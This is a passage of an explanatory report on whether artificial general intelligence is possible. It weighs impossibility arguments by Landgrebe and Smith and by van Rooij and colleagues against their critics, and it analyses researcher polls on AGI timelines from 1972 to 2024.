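Rapaport's objection to the emulation premise depends on the difference between simulation and emulation. A program simulates a person's behaviour if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, by whatever means. It emulates the person if it also goes through the same internal steps. Two sorting programs can put a list in the same order by different procedures, and either will do for someone who only wants a sorted list. Rapaport thinks most AI researchers want a machine within the range of human ability, and they don't need to copy any particular brain to get it. He compares Landgrebe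 and Smith to someone who argues that people can't reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, which may be true of ladders but overlooks rockets.

On the modelling premise, Rapaport distinguishes the claim that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems from the stronger claim that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the stronger claim, he argues, but nearly all their evidence supports only the weaker one. They write, for example, that modelling the nervous system is impossible with "any existing form of mathematics". To rule out future mathematics, they cite the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport answers that nobody before Newton and Leibniz could have foreseen calculus either.

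Landgrebe and Smith say that AGI is impossible in the same sense as solving the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. His proof assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction. Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith don't derive a comparable contradiction for AGI. They also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but nobody has identified a law that AGI would violate in the way that perpetual motion violates known laws of physics.

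Rapaport also objects that they demand too much of a machine. They want a self-driving car to be as reliable as a mathematical proof could make it, but he thinks the relevant question is whether it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers do. They cite a program's failure to recognise a pun or an urgent cry for help, and he replies that people make such mistakes too. Everyone acts on a simplified picture of the world, and Rapaport suggests that a mind that tried to take in everything would be unable to act.

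When the journal *Cosmos + Taxis* published *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* in 2024, Landgrebe and Smith responded by denying that their argument demands perfection. They say mathematics cannot capture how even a foraging parrot, let alone a person, deals with a situation it has never met, so engineers have no idea how to reproduce that ability at any level of exactness. Rapaport had asked what turbulence, one of their examples, has to do with thinking. They answer that the brain's blood supply is full of turbulence and that its electrical activity resembles it. They attribute the limit on modelling to human mathematical ability, which they think is good at describing regularities and almost certainly has a biological basis.

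This reply answers the charge of perfectionism, but it weakens the claim to a mathematical proof. If the obstacle is human mathematical talent, the claim that it is permanent is a conjecture about what people will discover. The reply also does not refute Rapaport's point that people might build an intelligent machine without modelling a brain.

Landgrebe and Smith rely on the principle that engineers can build an artefact to specification only if they have a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. Yet they concede in the same response that there is no mathematical model of how a tyre slows a car by friction. Manufacturers still make reliable tyres because they can test them. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that braking tests are much alike, whereas a general intelligence has to handle situations that nobody thought to test. That is a good reason to distrust an AGI that had passed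 only a limited set of tests, but it doesn't show that AGI is impossible.

Jonathan Simon, a philosopher at the Université de Montréal, makes a related objection with an analogy to hurricanes. Meteorologists can't predict exactly when and where a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, it may be possible to build something with human-level intelligence even if it is impossible to copy a particular person's brain. If so, Landgrebe and Smith's argument is a stronger objection to uploading oneself to a computer than to AGI.

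Simon also questions whether the brain is complex in their full sense, since scientists still debate how much chaos a healthy brain contains. He thinks some computer programs may have the features on the list. A neural network's parameters keep changing during training, and a small difference can change the result. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a logic system can produce output like that of a complex system without being one. That may be true, but most definitions of AGI concern the output.

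Simon argues that "coping" can mean two things, neither of which separates people from computers. People are bad at predicting hurricanes and stock market crashes, and imperfect computer models are among the best tools they have. If coping means getting by with rough approximations, computers can do it too. If it requires accurate models of complex systems, people don't cope either. Simon develops this objection in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the coping argument is flawed as he states it there, but deny that their book makes that argument.

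### The learning problem of van Rooij and colleagues

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, start by granting what Landgrebe and Smith reject. They assume that human thinking is a kind of computation, so that an algorithm with human abilities exists. They deny that anyone could find it in a realistic amount of time by learning from data about human behaviour. Iris van Rooij is a computational cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and her five co-authors work in cognitive science, neuroscience, computer science and philosophy.

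Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. The examples are drawn from a distribution, *D*, which specifies how likely each pair is. She has to find a program that fits in her computer's memory and behaves roughly as people do. They call this problem AI-by-Learning.

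They set a very low standard for "roughly". Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *B*(*s*) the set of those that a person might display in situation *s*. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like in a given situation, a program that picks at random will choose a human-like one 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program, *A*, only has to do slightly better than that:

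Probability that *A*(*s*) is in *B*(*s*) ≥ |*B*(*s*)| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The vertical bars mean the number of behaviours in a set, and *n* is the number of ones and zeros needed to describe a situation. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations become more complicated, but it has to stay above 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed number *d* once *n* is large enough. With *d* = 2 and *n* = 1,000, that threshold is one in a million. Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't have to succeed every time, but its chance of success has to meet the same kind of minimum.

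Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, *n*, and intractable if every method's steps grow faster than that. For example, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 100 when *n* = 10, and one that takes 2^*n* steps needs 1,024. A computer finishes both instantly. When *n* = 100, the first method needs 10,000 steps and the second needs about 10^30, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second some 40 trillion years. With a computer a thousand times faster, the second method could handle an *n* only about ten larger in the same time.

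Van Rooij and colleagues claim that AI-by-Learning is intractable, meaning that it is NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as difficult as every problem whose answers can be checked quickly. Nobody knows a fast method for solving any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Nobody has proved this, so the infeasibility that van Rooij and colleagues describe depends on that assumption.

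### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance, and a theorem that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022 implies that it is intractable. The input is a set of examples, each pairing a string of ones and zeros with one further digit, either 0 or 1. Either some small, fast program is guaranteed to predict the digit perfectly from the string, or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which is true. This is hard even though the two possibilities are very different, because finding the perfect program may mean searching through an enormous number of candidates.

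Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. The player could then use it as follows:

1. Treat each string as a "situation" and each digit as a "behaviour", and give the examples to Dr. Ingenia's method.
2. Run the method many times, because it succeeds only with a certain probability.
3. Test each program it produces on new examples and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

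If a perfect program exists, Dr. Ingenia's method will very probably find something better than chance within a reasonable number of runs, and if none exists, it can't. Every step is fast, so this would be a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist, a result they call the Ingenia Theorem.

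Most of the theorem's assumptions favour the engineer. Her data contain no errors or bias, she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and she knows that a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that real engineers have none of these advantages, so their problem must be even harder. They infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human in casual use but behaves unlike a person in an exponentially large number of situations. They don't think building one ability at a time would help, because if engineers could quickly build the parts and quickly join them, they would have a fast way of building the whole.

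Two features of the problem limit what the theorem could show about AGI even if the proof were sound. First, the engineer may use any method, but her only information about people is examples of their behaviour. A team that scanned brains, or a machine that learned from the results of its own actions, would have other information. Second, the problem requires human-like behaviour, whereas the standard in OpenAI's charter, for instance, is better work than humans do, whether or not the machine does it as a human would.

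### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the meaning of *D* changes partway through the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction it can be almost any distribution, including the artificial strings and digits of Perfect-vs-Chance. A method that learns well from human behaviour might fail completely on those strings. The player then couldn't use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

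In Guerzhoy's view, van Rooij and colleagues have proved only that no fast method can learn *every* pattern that a fast process could generate. Computer scientists had known for decades that some easily computed functions are too hard to learn from examples. But human behaviour is far from arbitrary. A list of people's chess moves, for example, follows the rules of chess, and a learning method can take advantage of that.

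To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy applies its reasoning to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics isn't specific to human behaviour, so if the proof worked, it would also show that recognising the images in ImageNet is intractable. But a neural network learned to do this in 2012. Guerzhoy adds a simpler example, since one could answer that the network succeeded at a task that really is intractable. The same proof would apply to learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, which is plainly easy.

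He compares the error to a mistake about SAT, the problem of determining whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. SAT is hard in general, but some versions are easy, such as those in which each condition involves only two variables. The general result therefore doesn't show that a particular set of conditions is hard to check. Similarly, an argument that human behaviour is hard to learn has to address human behaviour specifically.

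One defence is that the proof uses only distributions from which a fast process could draw examples, not completely arbitrary ones. According to Guerzhoy, both the paper and van Rooij herself imply that this restriction is significant. He replies that it still allows far too many distributions. A cryptographic hash function, for instance, runs quickly but scrambles data so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards to the original. Its output is unlearnable in practice, but nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour contains anything like it.

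Another defence starts from van Rooij and colleagues' claim that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. If so, some human behaviour consists of running algorithms whose results are impossible to learn. Guerzhoy finds two problems with this defence. People who work through a long calculation write down the intermediate steps, and a machine given those steps may learn the task much more easily. People may also mostly use well-known algorithms, in which case the training data could include computer code for them. It is possible to construct an unlearnable task, such as predicting messages that someone has encrypted with a secret key. But another person couldn't predict those messages either, so a machine that failed would not fall short of human ability.

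Guerzhoy thinks that any repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Convolutional neural networks learn quickly from photographs because their design suits the structure of natural images. A child learning to behave like the people around her has a similar advantage because evolution has shaped her brain. Guerzhoy accepts that engineers may never find the right biases for AGI, but he knows of no proof that they can't.

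Guerzhoy's objection shows that the theorem doesn't prove human-like AI is intractable. The reduction works only for a learning method that succeeds on every distribution, and building AGI doesn't require such a method. The objection doesn't show that AGI is feasible, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it is. Learning human behaviour could still be intractable for reasons nobody has yet proved.

### From the theorem to the headline

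Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk van Rooij gave before the paper appeared, described the result more cautiously than the paper does. According to its summary, learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That qualification allows that better assumptions might make the problem easier.

The public announcement was much more categorical. ScienceBlog reprinted it under the headline *Team claims human-level AI is impossible*, which the site may have written itself.

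| Version | What it claims | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Ingenia Theorem | AI-by-Learning is intractable | Covers only learning from examples of behaviour |
| Abstract of the paper | Creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable | Doesn't mention learning from examples |
| Introduction to the paper | Anything like a human mind is "astronomically unlikely" in the short run | Gives the short run as the next few decades or so |
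| Guest in the announcement | There will never be enough computing power for AGI | Specifies AGI made "using machine learning" |
| Van Rooij in the announcement | Creating AGI is "impossible" | Distinguishes what is possible in principle from what is doable |
| Headline | Human-level AI is impossible "ever" | Attributes the claim to the team |

The researchers were partly responsible for broadening the claim, since the paper's abstract already omits the restriction to learning from examples. In the announcement, Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud, also says that even with every advantage there is "no conceivable method" of achieving what big technology companies promise. The theorem doesn't support that, because it doesn't cover methods that use other kinds of information. Her prediction that people would run out of natural resources first would follow only if learning human behaviour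 were itself intractable, and Guerzhoy says the proof fails to establish this.

The headline also omits that van Rooij and colleagues describe AGI as "possible in principle but provably infeasible". They doubt that people can build it in practice, but a survey that asked only whether AGI is possible might well record them as answering yes.

Much of the paper makes a more modest argument, against the claim that AGI is *inevitable*. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that calling success inevitable requires a procedure that is sure to find the right program in a realistic amount of time, and nobody has produced one. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. That point holds whether or not AI-by-Learning is intractable.

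### Whether these authors refute the consensus claim

The claim that no serious researcher doubts AGI is false if even one of these authors is a serious researcher. Penrose shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics, and van Rooij and colleagues published their theorem in a peer-reviewed journal. One of van Rooij's co-authors, Antonina Kolokolova, belongs to a computer science department, so an objection that philosophers and cognitive scientists aren't the relevant experts would not exclude her. The flaw in the proof doesn't justify excluding her either, because a poll of researchers should count the views they hold even when their arguments are bad.

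Neither these publications nor the critics' replies can show how many researchers doubt or accept that AGI is feasible. Rapaport thinks the obstacles are research problems that people may overcome, but Guerzhoy takes no position on feasibility, and a critic can reject a proof of impossibility and still doubt AGI for other reasons. The doubters' qualifications don't make them right. Landgrebe and Smith have not shown that future mathematics will be unable to model complex systems, or that AGI would require such a model, and van Rooij and colleagues have not shown that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the artificial data in their proof.

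## Small polls of conference participants and eminent researchers, 1972 to 2018

Most early attempts to count the researchers who doubt AGI were small polls of conference participants or well-known researchers. At one conference in 2006, 41% of respondents said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. At another in 2018, 2% said human-level AI would never exist. Differences in question wording and audience probably explain most of this gap.

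### Michie's computer scientists, 1972

Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at the University of Edinburgh, tried out a questionnaire on a small group of colleagues in June 1972. They were meeting at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, to discuss the social implications of their work. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, reports from archival records that Michie gave them two copies, one for the first day and one for the last. They had to estimate when machines would reach roughly adult human intelligence, on a scale from five to fifty years. Michie later sent the same questionnaire to 67 British and American computer scientists.

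Michie (1973) published the answers in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* as a graph with five points. He said little about how he had chosen the 67, except that they worked "in, or close to, the machine intelligence field". Müller and Bostrom's paper, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, gives the points as percentages: 0% for 5 years, 1% for 10, 17% for 20, 19% for 50 and 25% for more than 50. These add up to only 62%, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, 18 of 62 respondents expected adult-level machine intelligence within 20 years, 19 chose 50 years and 25 chose more than 50. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022.

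Michie apparently offered no way to answer "never". Someone who thought that machines would never reach the human level could only choose "more than 50 years" or leave the question blank, so the 25 people who chose "more than 50 years" might include many who thought this or none. Michie also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Anyone who saw a substantial risk presumably thought such machines were possible, but those who saw a negligible risk may have thought them either impossible or possible and harmless.

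### The AI@50 vote, 2006

Dartmouth College held the AI@50 conference fifty years after the summer workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with wireless voting devices over three days. The organisers didn't publish the results but gave them to Müller and Bostrom, who printed a selection. One question was about the earliest date machines would "be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence".

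| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% |
| Never | 50 | 41% |

The wording echoes the conjecture in the original workshop's proposal that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". This is a much higher standard than most definitions of AGI set. A machine could do every office job and still fail to simulate some aspect of human intelligence, such as a comedian's timing. *AI@50 Survey*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, reports researcher Luke Muehlhauser's suggestion that some voters may have thought the question was partly about consciousness.

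Another vote on the same day supports the idea that the words "every aspect" account for many of the "never" answers. The organisers asked when people would understand the architecture of the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Only 15 of the 110 people who answered said "never". If these were the same people who answered the first question, 13 of the original 123 skipped this one. Even if all 15 who said "never" and all 13 who skipped the question were among the 50 who had said "never" to the first, the other 22 must have expected people to understand the brain well enough one day. Some of them may have thought that nobody would ever use that understanding to build the machine, but they more likely doubted that a machine could simulate *everything*.

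Descriptions of the voters conflict. Ben Goertzel and two colleagues, who later ran their own poll, called them a handpicked group of academic AI researchers. Muehlhauser thought that many were probably college students. Müller, who was there, writes in his paper with Bostrom that the group included many prominent researchers (among them every living participant in the 1956 workshop), a few theoreticians, and graduate students funded by DARPA, the American military's research agency. The totals don't separate students' votes from professors', so the 41% doesn't represent experienced researchers alone.

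### Two polls of people interested in AGI, 2009 and 2011

Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 participants in AGI-09, a March 2009 conference in Washington for people trying to build AGI. Their paper, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), reports that the 21 included six doctoral students, four faculty members, researchers from companies and independent organisations, and a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research. They filled in a paper questionnaire that was not anonymous, and nobody recorded how many people had declined.

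The questionnaire covered four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grader (about nine years old), doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing human intelligence. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) gives the median dates for the Turing test as 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The median dates for a 50% chance of the next two milestones were 2030 for third-grade problem-solving and 2045 for Nobel-quality science.

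*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the academic version, reports that every respondent gave at least some chance that some milestones would be reached within decades. A respondent who thought only that a computer might pass a school exam would fit that description, so the finding is weaker than it sounds. A blog post with almost the same title as the magazine version, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), notes that a significant percentage answered "never" for some milestones, particularly superhuman intelligence. So even this audience included people who doubted part of what the conference was about.

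In the magazine version, Goertzel and colleagues wrote that their results broadly "concur" with the AI@50 vote, since both suggest that significant numbers of informed people expect AGI around the middle of the century. The results are similar only in that some people in each poll held this view. Most AGI-09 respondents expected human-level AI within decades, while only 23 of the 123 voters at AI@50 (19%) chose any date up to 2056.

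Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, polled participants at a machine intelligence conference in January 2011. Thirty-five people replied anonymously, a response rate of 41%. They were asked by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "human-level machine intelligence", assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. Sandberg reported median answers of 2028, 2050 and 2150 in his blog post *When will we get our robot overlords?* (Anders3, 2011). He found no real differences between philosophers, AI researchers and other academics.

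Medians like these can hide many answers of "never". The median of 35 answers is the 18th, counting from the earliest date, and it would stay the same if the 17 people who gave later dates had all said "never". Sandberg called his poll "a small study of a self selected group" and said that it didn't prove anything in particular. He added that people who answer this kind of survey seem to think about the subject in similar ways.

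### Müller and Bostrom's four groups, 2012 to 2013

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried to avoid relying on a single audience. They sent the same online questionnaire to four groups:

- participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI (PT-AI), most of whom did no technical work and many of whom were critical of grand claims about AI
- participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012
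- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (EETN), which admits only published researchers
- the 100 most cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine.

They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level" because they thought these terms would provoke resistance or associate the questionnaire with a particular camp. Respondents were to assume that science continued without major negative disruption. They chose the years, from 2012 to 5000, by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. For each probability, they could instead tick a box marked "never".

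| Group | Invited | Answered | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association | About 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 responses, which helps explain why the overall median for a 50% chance is 2040 even though the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. The median for eminent researchers is 2050, as shown in the fourth row. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, following Bostrom's 2014 book, gives that group's medians as 2022, 2040 and 2075. Those are the figures for all four groups combined, so someone may have copied the wrong row.

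The "never" answers are easy to misread because their meaning depends on the probability the question asked about. A respondent who ticked "never" for 90% was saying that HLMI would never become 90% likely, but could still have thought it 80% likely.

| Probability | "Never" answers | What the answer implies about HLMI ever existing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 (1.2%) | Less than a 10% chance |
| 50% | 7 (4.1%) | Less than an even chance |
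| 90% | 28 (16.5%) | Less than a 90% chance |

Only the two people in the first row come close to saying that HLMI is impossible. If everyone answered consistently, those two are also among the seven, and the seven are among the 28. Most of the 28 therefore thought that HLMI would probably exist one day but were not nearly certain of it. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the 28 could not have been thinking of a nuclear war or the collapse of research. Müller and Bostrom don't break down these answers by group, so the philosophers may have given most of them, or hardly any. They also left these answers out of the averages, so the median of 2075 for a 90% chance describes only the people who named a year.

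Their first question produced many more apparent deniers. Respondents could tick any number of research approaches that might contribute to HLMI, and 17.8%, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Taken literally, that answer means HLMI will never exist, yet only two people (1%) said "never" at the 10% level. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Tom Ziemke, one of the respondents, complained that the first question should have included an answer such as "I doubt that the aim will ever be achieved". Some doubters may have ticked the "No method" box because it was the closest answer available.

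PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, which includes Ziemke's comment, also identifies one of the deniers, J. Mark Bishop, who wrote that the question about dates forced him to answer "never". He accepted that machines might match people in some narrow professions, but couldn't seriously imagine an algorithm with the understanding needed to combine them all, and he cited Dreyfus and Searle. He also suspected that the sample had "an over-optimistic bias". Another respondent, C. D. Spyropoulos, didn't believe that a digital machine could combine many different human abilities, but thought that biological computers might do much better.

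### The doubters who didn't reply

Hubert Dreyfus, one of the world's best-known critics of AI, had been a keynote speaker at the PT-AI conference but refused to take part in the poll of its participants. Müller and Bostrom had urged people in the invitation to answer even, or especially, if they thought the exercise futile. Dreyfus told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", and added that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided.

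Müller and Bostrom checked whether this was a general problem. They picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer, which three did. The two highly cited authors expected HLMI earlier than their group had. The PT-AI participant's date for a 50% chance was 55 years later than the group's median but earlier than its mean, which a few very distant dates had raised. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but said that the sample was too small for confidence. The check is also weak because the 25 people who did not answer either time are the most likely to share Dreyfus's attitude.

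Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people, of whom 379 didn't reply and two said that HLMI would never be even 10% likely. If none of the 379 agreed with those two, 0.4% of the people invited held that view, and if all of them agreed, 69% did. The true figure was surely nowhere near 69%, since people usually ignore questionnaires because they are busy, but the data don't rule out 5% or 10%.

### The Prague poll, 2018

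The AI companies GoodAI and SingularityNET polled people at a joint conference on human-level AI in Prague in 2018. Robitzski's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* reports that 37% thought people would create human-level AI within 10 years, 28% thought it would take 20 years, and 2% thought it would never exist. The article doesn't account for the remaining 33%. It also doesn't give the exact question or the number of respondents, so the 2% could be one person out of 50.

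The companies that ran the poll were trying to build AGI themselves. GoodAI's head, Marek Rosa, told the conference that general AI could happen "any day". Goertzel, who ran SingularityNET, said it was less than ten years away. Others at the conference were less sure. Irakli Beridze, who headed a United Nations centre on AI and robotics, said that "we may never have AGI". The AI researcher Kenneth Stanley guessed "between 20 and 2,000 years" in a round of predictions made mostly for fun. Neither man was claiming that AGI is impossible, so the 2% doesn't show how uncertain the participants were.

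### Why "never" ranged from 41% to 2%

| Poll | Answers | What the machine had to do | "Never" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | About 62 | Show intelligence at adult human level | Apparently not offered |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | Reach four separate milestones | Some, mainly for superhuman AI |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 | Have human-level intelligence | Not in Sandberg's summary |
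| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Do most professions as well as a typical person | 1.2%, 4.1% or 16.5% |
| Prague, 2018 | Not given | Be "human-level AI" | 2% |

The AI@50 voters were asked about the most demanding target. They also had to choose a single answer, which made "never" a natural choice for people who thought success was unlikely but possible. A voter who saw a 30% chance that machines would ever simulate all of human intelligence might reasonably have chosen it. On Müller and Bostrom's form, the same person would have named a year for a 10% chance and ticked "never" for 50% and 90%. AI@50's 41% is therefore probably best compared with the 4.1% who ticked "never" at the 50% level.

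The audiences also differed. People who consider AGI impossible seldom attend conferences about building it. AI Impacts describes the AGI-09 participants as "probably highly selected for being optimistic", and the same reasoning applies to the Prague participants. AI@50 celebrated the history of AI, so people had reason to attend even if they doubted AGI.

Müller and Bostrom's data suggest that the audience polled affected the dates less than one might expect. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was only eight years later among the theorists at PT-AI than among the AGI enthusiasts. But half of the PT-AI participants didn't answer, so the similarity may partly reflect which theorists were willing to name a date. The groups disagreed much more about what would follow HLMI. The median AGI participant gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within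 30 years of it, whereas the median highly cited author gave 50%.

### What 21 answers can rule out

Even if Goertzel and his colleagues had drawn the 21 people they polled at AGI-09 at random from all AI researchers, and none had expressed any doubt about AGI, the poll could not have ruled out that one researcher in eight doubts AGI. The 95% upper limit on the share of doubters in the field, calculated as for The Conversation's five experts, would be about 13%.

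The respondents were not a random sample, which matters far more than their small number. If 30% of all AI researchers doubted AGI, and a doubter were one-tenth as likely as a believer to attend an AGI conference, three doubters would attend for every 70 believers, making up about 4% of the audience. The chance that 21 people drawn at random from this audience would include no doubters is 41%, compared with about one in 1,800 if they were drawn from the whole field. Polling more of the audience would not help, because even a poll of everyone there would find about 4% doubters, not 30%.

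A list of highly cited authors is better in this respect because people are included for their citations, not their enthusiasm about AGI. They still choose whether to reply, however, and 71 of the 100 researchers Müller and Bostrom contacted did not.

### What the polls show about change over time

The fall from 41% to 2% between 2006 and 2018 doesn't reliably measure the change in the share of AI researchers who reject AGI, because the organisers also changed the question, the audience and the form of the answer. Some of the fall may reflect a real shift in opinion, since machine learning made rapid progress during those years, but the results don't show how much. There is no earlier figure to compare with the 41%, because Michie apparently didn't offer "never" as an answer.

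Some people at AI conferences answered "never" in the polls of 2006, 2009, 2012 to 2013 and 2018. The polls also show that many AGI enthusiasts already expected human-level AI within a few decades in 2009, years before ChatGPT.

Michie's results are evidence against the common story that early AI researchers all expected quick success. Fewer than a third of his respondents expected adult-level machine intelligence within 20 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that their median estimate of 50 years was longer than the 30 to 40 years in almost all later surveys. She cautions that respondents seem to have had only five answers to choose from, so some who chose 50 years may have been thinking of 35. The later polls also drew heavily on AGI enthusiasts, so their shorter estimates don't show that computer scientists in general had become more optimistic.

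Small changes in the dates mean even less. The median date for an even chance was 2040 at AGI-09, 2050 in Sandberg and Bostrom's poll and 2040 among the AGI participants of 2012. Many people were in both of the first two audiences, and all three polls took place within four years. Researchers are unlikely to have become ten years more pessimistic and then ten years more optimistic in that time. Different wording and a few dozen different respondents are enough to move a median by a decade.

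Measuring a change in opinion requires asking the same kind of people the same question more than once. Müller and Bostrom suggested repeating their exact questionnaire for this reason. When Oren Etzioni polled AAAI fellows in 2016, he asked about superintelligence instead, which made his results hard to compare with theirs. The much larger surveys that AI Impacts has since repeated also began in 2016. They sample researchers who have published papers at leading AI conferences.

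## Large surveys of published AI researchers since 2016

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has run the same large survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She and her colleagues write individually to people who have recently published at leading AI venues, whether or not they have shown any interest in AGI. The results are therefore much better evidence about the field than the conference polls. But the survey mainly asks when machines will outperform people, and the standard analysis turns every answer into a probability curve that eventually reaches 100%. This makes the survey a poor way to count researchers who think AGI is impossible, though it is a reasonable way to find out when researchers expect it.

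### Four rounds of one questionnaire

The first two rounds went to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main conferences in machine learning, a field where researchers publish mostly at conferences. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the second round reached about 4,271 people from a random half of the authors, because another survey was using the other half.

In 2023, Grace's team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). They collected about 21,800 names from a year's publications and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). They also began offering every respondent $50, after a pilot showed that payment substantially increased replies.

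| Fielded | Authors surveyed | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | Half of NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | Six venues | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | The same six venues | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

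The 2016 response rate comes from Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, then revised it to 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning.

AI Impacts published the results of the fourth round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. This round had 1,198 fewer respondents than the 2023 survey, although AI Impacts mistakenly describes it on its website as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and then removed replies from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The answers were more than 18 months old when published, so they record what researchers thought before the release of GPT-5.

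The expected date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the second and third rounds, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The addition of new publication venues doesn't explain the change, because the 58% of respondents in 2023 who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave answers very similar to everyone else's. The expected date for full automation of labor (FAOL) has been less steady, moving 28 years later, then 48 years earlier, then another 18 years earlier.

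Changes in the expected *wait* look larger than changes in the expected date because part of the wait passes between surveys. In 2022, AI Impacts wrote that the timeline had become about eight years shorter since 2016. The date had moved by two years, from 2061 to 2059, and the other six were the years between the surveys. Portfolio reports that the wait fell from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024. Of that 27-year drop, 19 years reflect a change of opinion.

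### The 2019 survey that went back to the same people

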